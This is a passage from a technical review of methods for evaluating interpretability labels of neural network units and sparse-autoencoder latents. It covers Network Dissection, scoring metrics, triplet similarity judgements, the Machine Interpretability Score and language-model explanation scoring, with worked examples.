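The calculation assumes that raters make mistakes independently. If a photograph shows a round table that looks like a wheel at thumbnail size, the second and third raters are likely to make the same mistake as the first, and the method will assign 99% confidence to a wrong answer. Researchers can check for this by including photographs whose contents they already know and seeing whether the errors are concentrated on the same photographs.

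That check only detects mistakes about what is in a picture. Raters who all call the invented unit "wheel" describe its street scenes correctly but are wrong about the unit, and their agreement score would still be perfect. A hundred more raters who saw the same pictures would make the same mistake.

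## Comparing concepts with human labels and similarity judgements

Labels that people made beforehand don't depend on what a unit's top-activating pictures show. For example, someone who outlines every wheel in a collection of photographs will include bicycle wheels as well as car wheels. Researchers can then run the whole collection through the network and calculate how closely the unit's responses match the outlines.

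### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, turned this idea into a standard procedure for image networks. They merged several collections of labelled images into one, called Broden, which covers about 1,200 colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. For parts and objects, it marks the exact pixels. Labelling a unit takes five steps:

1. Record the unit's response at every position in every image.
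2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of these responses exceed.
3. Enlarge each response map to the size of its image and keep the regions that reach the threshold. These regions are the unit's mask.
4. For every concept, divide the number of pixels that are in both the mask and the labelled region by the number that are in either.
5. Give the unit the label with the highest score, provided that the score is above 0.04.

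The score in step 4 is the intersection over union, added up over the images before dividing:

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum |M_k \cap L_c|}{\sum |M_k \cup L_c|}$$

Here $M_k$ is the mask of unit $k$ and $L_c$ is the region labelled with concept $c$. Suppose that the dataset has only three images, each divided into 100 squares, and that the unit is the invented "wheel" unit:

| Image | Labelled "wheel" | In the unit's mask | In both |
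|---|---|---|---|
| Car in the street | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Bicycle on a garage wall | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Empty street | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 12 | 8 | 5 |

The two regions together cover 12 + 8 − 5 = 15 squares, so "wheel" scores 5/15, or 0.33. If the car covers 30 squares, including all six in the mask, "car" scores 6/32, or 0.19, so the unit gets the label "wheel". The unit doesn't respond to the bicycle, which lowers the score for "wheel", but the label can't become "wheel on a road" because each of Broden's labels is a single English word.

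A threshold of 0.04 is lenient, because a mask the same size as the labelled region can meet it with 92% of the mask outside the region. Bau and colleagues found that changing the threshold altered how many units got a label but not how networks ranked against each other. The threshold is therefore acceptable for comparing networks, but meeting it is weak evidence for any single label.

A low score doesn't always mean a bad label, though. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) repeated the analysis with a program that outlines 1,825 concepts automatically. One unit in a network trained only to classify scenes scored just 0.09 for "airplane". Yet its strongest response distinguished photographs of aeroplanes from those of other objects with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Perhaps the unit responds to only part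 of each plane, which would lower the overlap without making the unit a poor detector.

The scoring method also puts common concepts at a disadvantage. The mask covers about 0.5% of all positions, so even a unit that responds only to a colour covering 20% of all pixels can't score more than about 0.005/0.20 = 0.025 for that colour, which is below the threshold.

### How the labels compared with people's own

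In 2017, Bau and colleagues also asked crowd workers to check their labels for units in an AlexNet trained to recognise places. Each worker saw 15 images with a unit's most active regions highlighted and judged whether a phrase described most of those regions. Some phrases came from Network Dissection and others from people who had described the same units in an earlier study.

| Layer | Units compared | Human description fits | Network Dissection label fits |
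|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The gap is partly due to how the researchers chose the units. They kept only units whose human descriptions one group of workers had already accepted, and then asked a second group to judge those descriptions again. The automatic labels were not preselected in this way. The results also don't cover the other 62 units in the last layer, where the human descriptions had failed.

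Both columns cover only the strongest responses. The overlap score uses the whole dataset, so it is stricter in this respect than the human check Bau and colleagues used to validate it.

### Concepts missing from the list

If a unit responds to something that people would recognise but Broden lacks, it either counts as uninterpretable or gets the name of the Broden concept that overlaps with it most. Bau and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and blame a shortage of suitable colours and textures for the low score in AlexNet's first layer. In the fourth layer, a unit that a person had described as "horizontal lines" got the label "crosswalk".

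In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) measured how much the choice of labelled images affects the labels given to neurons. They labelled the same neurons in a scene classifier twice, once using ADE20k and once using Pascal, which are both collections within Broden. Of 123 neurons, 60 got very different labels.

| Neuron | ADE20k label | Score | Pascal label | Score |
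|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant | 0.082 | potted plant | 0.194 |
| 386 | autobus | 0.067 | bus | 0.200 |
| 239 | pool table | 0.069 | horse | 0.171 |
| 384 | washer | 0.043 | bicycle | 0.201 |
| 446 | pool table | 0.193 | TV | 0.086 |

The first two rows are differences in wording, but the other three are not. A neuron could respond to both pool tables and horses, as polysemantic neurons do. Ramaswamy and colleagues considered this, but found that the label from one collection usually scored below 0.04 on the other. Both labels could also be wrong. A washing machine's door and a bicycle's wheels are both round, so neuron 384 may respond to a shape that neither collection has a name for, and its label would then be the nearest match in each. The mask also changes between collections, because the threshold depends on the neuron's responses to the images used.

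Concepts defined as directions have the same problem. Ramaswamy and colleagues used TCAV to find a direction for each of 32 concepts in each of two photograph collections. The directions detected their concepts well within their own collection. But the cosine similarity between the two directions for the same concept averaged about 0.08, which is nearly perpendicular. Two random halves of a single collection would also give somewhat different directions, so the collections may not account for the whole difference. Still, the direction found for "box" depends on the choice of photographs as well as on the network.

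The differences also appear in explanations of whole classes. With ADE20k, the most important concepts for "hockey arena" included a grandstand, a goal and an ice rink, while with Pascal they were "plaything" and "road". Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using labelled images that resemble the network's training data, which is sensible but doesn't help when the suitable images have no labels.

Labels also record what annotators marked when it was their job to look, which can differ from what other viewers notice. In the same study, 125 crowd workers chose from a list the concepts present in an image. They recognised 72% of the concepts present when the list had eight entries and 57% when it had 32. A unit can therefore closely match a human label even when people using the explanation overlook the labelled concept.

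### Which scores detect a wrong label

Intersection over union is only one way to score how well a unit's responses match a set of labels. In 2025, Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 such scores with two sanity checks. Each check introduces errors into a correct set of labels for a unit, which should lower a useful score. The *missing labels test* removes half of the labels at random, as if the description were too narrow. The *extra labels test* adds as many wrong labels as there were correct ones, as if the description were too broad.

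Suppose a neuron responds to 20 of 100,000 images and exactly those 20 have the label, so every score starts at 1. Here, *recall* is the share of activating images that have the label, and *precision* is the share of labelled images that activate the neuron.

| Score | Half the labels removed | 20 wrong labels added |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection over union | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Recall | 0.5 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 0.5 |
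| Accuracy | 0.9999 | 0.9998 |

Recall doesn't count wrong labels, and precision doesn't count missing ones. Either error hardly changes accuracy, because nearly all images have neither the label nor the response. This is a serious weakness of accuracy for evaluating SAE latents, because each latent is active on few inputs.

To pass, a score had to fall by more than 0.001 for over 90% of neurons, both for real neurons in vision and language models and for simulated neurons that matched their labels perfectly. Five scores passed: intersection over union, F1 (a combination of precision and recall), ordinary correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision–recall curve. Recall, precision, accuracy, rank correlation and several others failed. Correlation also failed when half of the inputs were those that activated the neuron most strongly and half were random, a shortcut used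 in several studies of language models.

Experiments in which people choose between two photographs can fail to detect that a participant's idea of a concept is too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues class the 2023 study of nine vision models as closely related to a score called AUC, the probability that a random activating input ranks above a random non-activating one. AUC failed the extra labels test. If a unit responds to pets and a participant thinks it responds to animals, the participant will still choose correctly whenever the other photograph shows no animal, which is nearly always the case when the concept is rare.

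Oikarinen and colleagues point out that passing the checks doesn't make a score good, so they also tested the scores on neurons whose function they knew, such as the output neurons of classifiers. On a scale where 1 means that every correct description outranks every incorrect one, correlation reached 0.88, intersection over union 0.81 and recall 0.67. Network Dissection's choice of intersection over union is therefore reasonably good, although any score can only be used to rank the descriptions on the list.

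### Changing one attribute at a time

A latent may match a label well because it responds to something that often appears with the labelled concept. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, using pairs of images that differ in one attribute. They trained SAEs on the outputs of the vision models CLIP and DINOv2, and used the labelled datasets CUB, which covers 312 bird attributes, and COCO, which covers 80 kinds of object in everyday scenes.

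An SAE may split "striped belly" between latents that each respond to it in different birds, so Klotz and colleagues allowed up to three latents per attribute. They picked the latent that best matched the labelled images, set aside the images it covered, and repeated this with the rest until another latent no longer improved the F1 score. They counted the attribute as detected if any of the chosen latents was active. These groups matched the labels better than single latents did, but both did much worse than a simple classifier trained directly on the model's outputs. The outputs therefore contain information about the attributes that the SAEs don't isolate in a few latents.

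To make the image pairs, the researchers had an image generator edit photographs. For birds, it changed one attribute, such as a solid breast to a spotted one. For COCO, it removed one kind of object. After discarding failed edits, they had 2,933 pairs of birds and 2,534 pairs of scenes. Their score, TAPAScore, is

$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}},$$

where $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the average change in detection of the added attribute and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the average change for the removed one. Suppose that after ten edits from "solid" to "spotted", detection of "spotted" switches on six times and off once, while detection of "solid" switches off four times. Then $\Delta_{\text{add}} = 0.5$, $\Delta_{\text{rem}} = -0.4$ and the score is 0.9. For an SAE with random, untrained weights, the score was close to zero, as it should be. Three scores from earlier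 work didn't reliably separate trained SAEs from untrained ones, and one of them was higher for the untrained SAE.

The test is useful for cases like "sports ball". The top four images for the latent that best matched this label were all tennis scenes, but one had neither the label nor a visible ball. This resembles the invented unit that needs a road. A latent for tennis will match the "sports ball" label fairly well, but it may stay active after someone removes the ball.

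Klotz and colleagues varied the number of latents from 128 to 4,096. A larger dictionary offers more chances for accidental matches, so they subtracted the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. For CLIP, the adjusted match with labels often kept improving as the dictionary grew, while TAPAScore stopped improving or fell. This difference was clearest for a TopK SAE, which allows a fixed number of active latents per image. On birds, its match with labels improved up to 2,048 latents, but its TAPAScore peaked early and dropped sharply. On COCO, TAPAScore rose until about 512 to 1,024 latents and then fell for most types of SAE.

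Klotz and colleagues conclude that moderate dictionary sizes are best, which is reasonable for CLIP but less so as a general rule. For DINOv2, the declines were milder, and one type of SAE did best on birds at the largest sizes. The bird dataset may also be too small for large dictionaries. For two types of SAE, the error in reconstructing new bird images rose as the dictionary grew, which they attribute to overfitting. Larger dictionaries trained on millions of images might behave differently.

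The edits also do not always change a single attribute cleanly. In a blind recheck of bird pairs that had passed the automatic filter, people rejected about one in ten. Detection of attributes that the edit should have left alone changed in about 21% of cases for birds and 12% for COCO. Klotz and colleagues consider this low, but a fifth is a lot. In a TopK SAE, some of this change may be unavoidable, because only a fixed number of latents can be active at once, so a latent that becomes active can displace another.

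### Choosing the odd one out of three objects

Labels describe one concept at a time, but people also judge how concepts relate to each other, for example that a lizard is more like a dog than a fern. Researchers measure this with *triplet judgements*, in which a person sees three objects and picks the odd one out. The choice shows which two objects the person finds most alike. There is no planted wrong item, as there is in an intruder test.

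A network can do the same task without any training for it. Researchers take its activations for the three images, multiply each pair of activation vectors together (the dot product), and treat the pair with the largest result as the most similar. Suppose a layer has just two units, one for "green" and one for "animal":

| Image | Green | Animal |
|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 3 | 1 |
| Fern | 3 | 0 |
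| Dog | 1 | 2 |

The dot product is $3 \times 3 + 1 \times 0 = 9$ for lizard and fern, 5 for lizard and dog, and 3 for fern and dog. Lizard and fern have the highest value, so the network's odd one out is the dog, whereas most people would presumably choose the fern. A model's score is the share of triplets on which its choice matches people's. Guessing would score 33%.

*Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) found that a model's size and architecture made essentially no difference to how well it matched human judgements. The training data and objective mattered much more. The 2023 study of individual units also found no benefit from size, although it measured something quite different.

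### The dimensions behind the choices

A single score shows how often a network and people agree, but not why. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues looked for the properties behind the choices people and networks make. They used 4.7 million human judgements about 1,854 objects and 20 million simulated choices from VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014.

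For each set of choices, the researchers described every object with a short list of non-negative numbers, mostly zeros, and adjusted the numbers until they predicted the choices. Each position in the list is a *dimension*, such as "food-related" or "round". This produced 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network. Two experts, who didn't know whether a dimension came from people or the network, then classified each one as semantic (about what the object is), visual, mixed or unclear. They agreed 82% of the time, and a third rater settled the rest.

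Most of the human dimensions were semantic, while the network's were more often visual or mixed. Four other networks also showed this visual bias, though it was smaller in CLIP, which learns from captions. The task could explain part of the difference between people and networks. People recognise the objects in the photographs and may compare what they know about them instead of how the pictures look, whereas the network's "choice" is calculated from one layer. But Mahner and colleagues selected the layer that matched people best, and the visual bias was even stronger in earlier layers.

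Some of the network's dimensions seemed to match human ones. Twelve people had named the network's dimensions from example images, and three standard checks supported the names: heatmaps, synthetic images that maximised a dimension, and photographs with altered colour, shape or background. Mahner and colleagues then paired each human dimension with the network dimension that correlated with it most, and the best pairs reached a correlation of about 0.8.

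The earlier checks had missed some differences, which appeared where the paired dimensions disagreed. In one pair, both dimensions seemed to be about animals. The human dimension was consistently high for animals, but the network's was very low for some animals and high for cages, mesh and some natural objects. In another pair, both seemed to be about string, but the network's dimension included objects that weren't string-like at all. Perhaps it responds to anything thin and curved.

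Mahner and colleagues removed dimensions one at a time to see which mattered most for each triplet. They found many triplets where people and the network made the same choice based mainly on different dimensions. High agreement on triplets is therefore weak evidence that the network has the concepts people use.

### Broad and fine distinctions

Triplets can test coarse or fine distinctions. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) introduced the Levels dataset, built from 473 people's judgements of three kinds of triplet. Coarse triplets contain objects from three broadly different categories, fine triplets contain objects from a single category, and class-boundary triplets test whether people notice that one object belongs to a different category.

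| Triplets | Models before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | One person against the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 36.1% (ViT-B) to 57.4% (DINOv2) | 65.7% to 68.6% | 61.9% |
| Fine | 46.0% (ViT-B) to 62.9% (DINOv1) | 58.9% to 62.9% | 65.9% |
| Class boundary | 70.4% (CapPa) to 93.7% (ViT-L) | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

Before fine-tuning, most models did well on class boundaries but much worse on coarse triplets. ViT-B, a supervised classifier, scored barely above chance on the coarse ones. Its training rewards separating lizards from ferns but does little to encourage placing lizards closer to dogs than to ferns.

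The last column, often called a noise ceiling, measures how often one person agrees with the majority of the others. A model can exceed it because the model is scored on how often it agrees with the overall majority. If four of five people choose the fern, a person agrees with the majority of the others 80% of the time on average, but a model that chooses the fern scores 100%. A score of 68% on coarse triplets therefore means that the model predicts the popular answer well, not that it perceives similarity better than people do.

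The fine-tuning method, AligNet, first adjusts one vision model's outputs to match human triplet choices, including how divided people were. This "teacher" then judges many new triplets of ImageNet photographs, and other models learn to reproduce its judgements. The method also made the models' uncertainty more human, raising its correlation with how long people took to answer coarse triplets from at most 0.18 to about 0.5. Two general-purpose models from 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, roughly matched or slightly beat the better vision models that had not been fine-tuned, but did worse than the fine-tuned ones.

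### Why the two kinds of score can disagree

A label score tests whether one unit responds to one named thing, while a triplet score tests the distances between whole patterns of activation and does not require any individual unit to mean anything. Either score can change drastically while the other stays exactly the same.

In 2017, Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, so that each new unit was a mixture of the old ones. They also adjusted the next layer to undo the rotation, so the network's predictions didn't change. The number of different concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. The extended version of the work, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), likewise concludes that a network's own units are much more interpretable than an arbitrary set of directions would be. But a rotation $Q$ leaves every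 dot product unchanged:

$$(Qx)\cdot(Qy) = x \cdot y$$

If the similarity judgements come from dot products, as in Mahner and colleagues' study, rotating the layer would not change the answer to any triplet. The layer's similarity score would therefore stay the same, even though most of its labels would disappear.

Similarities between images can also change while the units' labels stay the same. In the lizard example, tripling the "animal" unit's responses leaves the top 0.5% of them in the same places, so the unit's mask, label and overlap score don't change. But the dot product for lizard and dog rises from 5 to 21, while the one for lizard and fern stays at 9. The fern is now the odd one out, as it is for most people. This may help to explain why, in 2022, Muttenthaler and colleagues could make networks agree much better with human judgements using only linear transformations, which include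 this kind of rescaling. The networks may already have contained much of the relevant information but given it too little weight.

For the same reason, AligNet's better similarity scores don't show that people would find the units of the improved models easier to name. The tentative link between coarse similarity and understandable latents across six models gives some reason to hope they would. A direct test would be to train one SAE on a model before AligNet and another on the same model after it, then have people judge the latents from both.

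## Automated scores that stand in for human judges

People can judge a few dozen latents from an SAE, but not all of them. Even GoogLeNet, which is small by today's standards, has about 7,000 units. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of them with their two-choice task would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. Researchers who want to compare whole networks, or follow one network through training, therefore need a program that predicts how people would do on such tasks.

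### The Machine Interpretability Score

In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) replaced the people in the two-choice task with a measure of image similarity. Their Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) takes four steps to compute. The task uses nine images that activate the unit strongly (the strong examples, $E^+$), nine that activate it weakly (the weak examples, $E^-$), and two new images, $q^+$ and $q^-$, where $q^+$ is the right answer.

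1. Compare each new image with each example using DreamSim, a similarity measure whose developers tuned it to match human judgements. Average the results for each set of examples to get $s(q, E^+)$ and $s(q, E^-)$.
2. For each new image, subtract: $\Delta(q) = s(q, E^+) - s(q, E^-)$. A positive value means that the image looks more like the strong examples.
3. Turn the difference between the two images into a probability of choosing correctly, using the sigmoid function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, which converts any number into one between 0 and 1:

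$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha \cdot (\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-))\big)$$

4. Average $p$ over 20 such tasks with different images.

The constant $\alpha$ sets the program's confidence for a given difference. The paper gives its value as 0.16, but this can't be right if the formula multiplies the difference by $\alpha$. DreamSim's similarities lie between −1 and 1, so the difference in step 3 is at most 4 and no unit could score above $\sigma(0.64) \approx 0.65$. The paper reports scores of 0.99. Dividing by 0.16 gives a sensible range, so the researchers presumably did that instead.

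Suppose the new images for the invented "wheel" unit are a street scene and a bedroom. The street scene has a similarity of 0.60 to the strong examples and 0.30 to the weak ones, so its $\Delta$ is 0.30. The bedroom has similarities of 0.25 and 0.35, so its $\Delta$ is −0.10. The two $\Delta$ values differ by 0.40, and $\sigma(0.40/0.16) \approx 0.92$.

### How closely it matches people

Zimmermann and colleagues compared the MIS with the human answers from the 2023 study. They used 5% of the units to set $\alpha$, the only value they fitted to those answers. Across all the units, the correlation between the MIS and people's accuracy was 0.80. They estimated the noise ceiling at 0.82 by simulating new answers, treating each unit's observed accuracy as its true one. Observed accuracies are more spread out than true ones because they include random error, so the real ceiling is probably a little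 lower. Either way, even a better measure could hardly reach a higher correlation on these data.

The correlation between average scores for whole models was even higher, at 0.98, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. Two older similarity measures did just as well on models and much worse on units:

| Similarity measure | Correlation across models | Correlation across units |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 0.98 | about 0.5 |
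| DISTS | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| DreamSim | 0.98 | 0.80 |

Averaging over many units cancels out a measure's mistakes about individual ones. The comparison also has 14 data points from only nine models, because two appear in several settings. Those settings presumably include the versions of the task that the researchers made harder on purpose. If so, part of the 0.98 comes from people and the program both doing worse on harder tasks.

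The best evidence comes from a new experiment in which Zimmermann and colleagues calculated the MIS for untested units of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, then chose the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units in each network. The average MIS was 0.99 for the high groups, and 0.63 (GoogLeNet) and 0.59 (ResNet-50) for the low ones. They then had 236 crowd workers do the task. People did best on the high-scoring units, worse on randomly chosen units and worst on the low-scoring ones. Their accuracy was close to the predicted values, with a correlation of 0.85.

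Because the researchers made these predictions before collecting any answers, they can't have fitted the score to the results. The paper calls the experiment causal, but the researchers changed only which units people saw, not the units themselves. Choosing only extreme units also makes a high correlation easier to get. The experiment shows that the MIS can separate very clear units from very unclear ones, which is what someone would need to filter a large network, but it provides little evidence about whether the MIS ranks the units in between correctly.

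### Shortcuts copied from the human task

A program that imitates a task will also imitate its weaknesses. Rearranging the difference in step 3 shows that the MIS rewards elimination, as the human task does:

$$\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-) = \big[s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^-,E^+)\big] + \big[s(q^-,E^-) - s(q^+,E^-)\big]$$

Only the first bracket depends on the strong examples. Suppose a unit's weak examples all show corn and its strong examples have nothing in common. The two new images are equally similar to the strong examples, so the first bracket is 0. If the corn photograph has a similarity of 0.70 to the weak examples and the other photograph has 0.30, the second bracket is 0.40. The unit gets 0.92, the same score as the "wheel" unit, although a person couldn't tell from its strong examples what activates it.

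This would be easy to check by recalculating the score with only the first bracket. The check matters for the study's most ambitious result, a ranking of 835 vision models based on more than 70 million units. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that doing this with people would have cost over a billion dollars. The models' average scores ranged only from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet at the top, and models that classified ImageNet photographs more accurately tended to have lower scores (a correlation of about −0.5). But in 2026, Colin and colleagues measured how often people could succeed by elimination, and found that ResNet-50 and a vision transformer differed by 6.4 percentage points, more than half the range of those average scores. Some of the ranking could therefore reflect how recognisable the models' weak examples are.

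The MIS also relies on extreme images. For each unit, the researchers took the 200 images from ImageNet's training set that activated it most and the 200 that activated it least. They used 180 of each as examples and the remaining 20 of each as new images. When people were tested in 2023, their accuracy dropped sharply as soon as the new images were less extreme, so a high MIS doesn't show that people could predict the unit's response to an ordinary photograph. The program can easily use less extreme images, and the researchers repeated the ranking with images from the 2nd and 98th percentiles.

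### Descriptions that have to predict something

Researchers can use language models to automate the test with written descriptions. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's activations and briefly describe what the neuron responds to. A simulator, also a language model, then used the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token (a word or part of a word) in a passage without the activations marked. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

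OpenAI published descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, but acknowledged that GPT-4's descriptions were worse than human-written ones. According to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, human evaluators also judged the simulators to be worse than people.

The score can be too high for broad descriptions. EleutherAI, a research group that develops similar tools, gives the example of a latent that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". If the description just says "the word 'stop'", the simulator will predict activation on every "stop", but its predictions can still correlate highly with the real activations. The correlation depends on the passages used. If 1,012 tokens include ten cases of "stop" that activate the latent and two that don't, it is 0.91. If 100,000 tokens include ten that do and 90 that don't, which is closer to ordinary text, it is 0.32.

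*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied a stricter standard to the GPT-4 descriptions, requiring a neuron to activate on every text that refers to the described concept and on no others. Even the descriptions with the highest confidence had high error rates.

More recent SAE benchmarks usually score simpler predictions of whether a latent activates anywhere in a passage. In *C²R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a version of this test that follows *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) and runs on code from the SAEBench benchmark. They sampled 128 latents from each SAE. For each latent, one language model read 15 passages with the activating words marked and described the latent in at most 30 words. GPT-5-mini then read the description and 15 new passages, and listed the passages where it predicted the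 latent would activate. The score is the share of these predictions that are correct.

One of their examples is a latent for "words describing round or circular shapes". Of its 15 test passages, five mention something round and nine have nothing to do with roundness. The remaining passage, about the eleventh round of a racing series, is the only one that tests the concept's boundary, so a description as vague as "shapes" would score about as well as the correct one.

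### Matching 97.3% of answers with a correlation of 0.74

Jin and colleagues checked GPT-5-mini against three annotators. For each of 30 latents from two types of SAE, every annotator read the same marked passages as the model, wrote their own description and made 15 predictions, or 450 each. Having annotators repeat the whole procedure is a better check than having them approve the model's descriptions.

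| Agreement with GPT-5-mini | First annotator | Second annotator | Third annotator | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of matching predictions | 97.8% | 96.7% | 97.6% | 97.3% |
| Correlation of scores per latent | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.74 |

The model can give nearly the same answers as people and still produce scores that correlate with theirs at only 0.74, because the match rate measures agreement on individual predictions, while the correlation compares scores across latents. A match rate of 97.3% means that an annotator and the model disagreed on about 12 of 450 predictions. Each disagreement changes one latent's score by 1/15, or 6.7 percentage points. How much this affects the correlation depends on how much the latents' scores differ from each other.

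Suppose the 12 disagreements fall on 12 different latents. The average squared difference between the two sets of scores is then

$$D = \frac{12}{30} \times \left(\frac{1}{15}\right)^2 \approx 0.0018.$$

If both sets of scores have the same average and the same variance $V$, their correlation is $r = 1 - D/(2V)$. The correlation would be 0.98 if the standard deviation between latents were 20 points ($V = 0.04$), but 0.74 if it were about 6 points. The average score in this study was above 0.9 for most SAEs, so the latents' scores probably did vary this little. In a more varied set of latents, the same 12 disagreements would have barely lowered the correlation.

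The high match rate is good evidence that GPT-5-mini can replace a person in making these predictions. The correlation is a better guide for finding the clearest latents, but it is less certain. With only 30 latents, a correlation of 0.74 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5 to 0.87. The study doesn't report how well the annotators' scores correlated with each other, so we can't tell whether 0.74 is close to the noise ceiling.

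Small differences between SAEs are even harder to interpret. Four of the five designs scored between 0.912 and 0.924. If the scores of individual latents have a standard deviation of about 0.06, the average of 128 latents has a standard error of about 0.005, so the order of these four could easily be due to chance. The fifth, TopK, scored 0.876, which is a real difference by this measure.

### Coherence measures and their reliability

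A cheaper approach skips the description and measures how similar a concept's top-activating words are to each other. Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, compared several such measures with a description-and-prediction score like that of Bills and colleagues. One of them, UCI, comes from research on topic models and is based on how often two words $x$ and $y$ occur together:

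$$\text{UCI}(x,y) = \log\frac{P(x,y)+\epsilon}{P(x)\,P(y)}$$

Here $P$ is a probability estimated from a collection of texts, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that avoids taking the logarithm of zero. UMass is similar but divides only by $P(y)$. A newer measure, EmbCos, uses a language model to turn each word into a vector and calculates the cosine similarity of the two vectors.

The researchers tested these measures for *reliability*, whether a measure gives the same result when repeated, and *validity*, whether it measures what it is supposed to. They used 100 neurons and 100 SAE latents from Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The description-and-prediction score failed the reliability test because it changed too much between two runs. UCI and UMass failed because they changed too much between batches of text.

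As a test of validity, three people rated how understandable each concept was from 1 to 5. They gave separate ratings for the words that activated the concept and the words it made the model more likely to produce. For the activating words, the rank correlation with their ratings was 0.70 for EmbCos and 0.67 for the description-and-prediction score. Li and colleagues recommend EmbCos partly because it is far cheaper than the other score, which cost them about $1 per concept.

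EmbCos still agrees with people's ratings less closely than another person does. Kendall's tau, another measure of how well two rankings agree, was 0.56 between EmbCos and the ratings, compared with 0.77 on average between two raters. These values mean that EmbCos ordered about 78% of pairs of concepts the same way people did, while two people agreed on about 88%. EmbCos also can't detect a theme that has nothing to do with meaning, such as words that come just before a comma.

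The description-and-prediction score matched human judgements about as well as EmbCos did, even though it failed the reliability test. Averaging several runs would remove some of the random error but take more computation. Averaging can't fix a score that reliably measures the wrong thing, so validity is the more important test.

Later judges may be more consistent. In 2026, Jin and colleagues rescored their latents with GPT-5, and the new scores had correlations of 0.81 to 0.94 with those from GPT-5-mini. Three of the five SAE designs would still fall below the 0.9 threshold used in the 2024 study, though that threshold is for repeating one measurement, not for switching judges. Two language models from the same company could also share mistakes that people wouldn't make.

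Li and colleagues found only weak correlations, from 0 to 0.3, between the readability measures and measures of how much a concept affects the model's output. A high coherence score is therefore poor evidence that a concept strongly affects the output.

### The warning from topic models

After Chang and colleagues showed in 2009 that better predictions don't guarantee more understandable topics, topic-model researchers increasingly replaced human tests with automated coherence measures. These measures had agreed reasonably well with people's judgements of the topic models of the time. When topic models based on neural networks appeared, researchers kept using the old measures to claim that the new models were better. Hoyle and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, compared the measures with human ratings and intruder tests on newer models. They found that automated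 coherence could clearly favour one model when people's judgements showed no clear winner.

The UCI formula suggests one way this can happen. Suppose "dog" and "cat" each appear in 1% of passages and appear together in 0.1%. Ignoring $\epsilon$, their score is $\log 10 \approx 2.3$. Two obscure footballers who each appear in one passage in 10,000, always together, score $\log 10{,}000 \approx 9.2$. A model that produces topics full of such names will get an excellent coherence score, even though most people wouldn't recognise the names. If older models rarely produced topics like this, comparing their scores with human ratings wouldn't have revealed the problem.

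The same thing could happen with concepts in deep networks. Zimmermann and colleagues validated the MIS on individual channels and neurons, then used it in an exploratory comparison with SAE latents. In one layer of ResNet-50, the average MIS rose from 0.854 for the original units to as much as 0.922 for the latents. This may well be a real improvement, but they had no human answers for those latents.

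An earlier version of the method shows how easily a measure validated on one network can be used on another. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, used LPIPS to predict people's choices and found that it worked reasonably well only for early layers of a ResNet-50. They sensibly limited their main analysis to an early layer, but that layer came from a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten categories, while the human answers were for a network trained on ImageNet.

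### Checking a score again, and training on it

Researchers should compare a score with human judgements again whenever they apply it to a new type of network or unit, a different kind of data or a narrower range of scores, or change the judge. The check should use individual units as well as averages, since even LPIPS looked excellent on averages. It should include units from the middle of the range and units on which two automated measures disagree, which are the most likely to reveal a mistake.

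Testing the ResNet-50 result above with people would cost around $315, assuming 30 answers for each of 42 original units and 42 SAE latents at the 2023 estimate of about 12 cents per response. If people's accuracy varies by about 10 points between units, a seven-point difference between the two groups would be roughly three times its standard error.

Checking a score against human judgement matters more when researchers use the score to train or select concepts, because the search will exploit any gap between the two. Bills and colleagues tried a mild version of this by searching for high-scoring directions in GPT-2's activation space instead of scoring its existing neurons. They alternated between improving a direction's description and adjusting the direction itself. According to Bau Lab, the average score in one layer was 0.718 for these directions, compared with 0.147 for the layer's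 neurons. Some of the increase probably reflects clearer concepts, since neurons often mix several things, but the score can't show how much.

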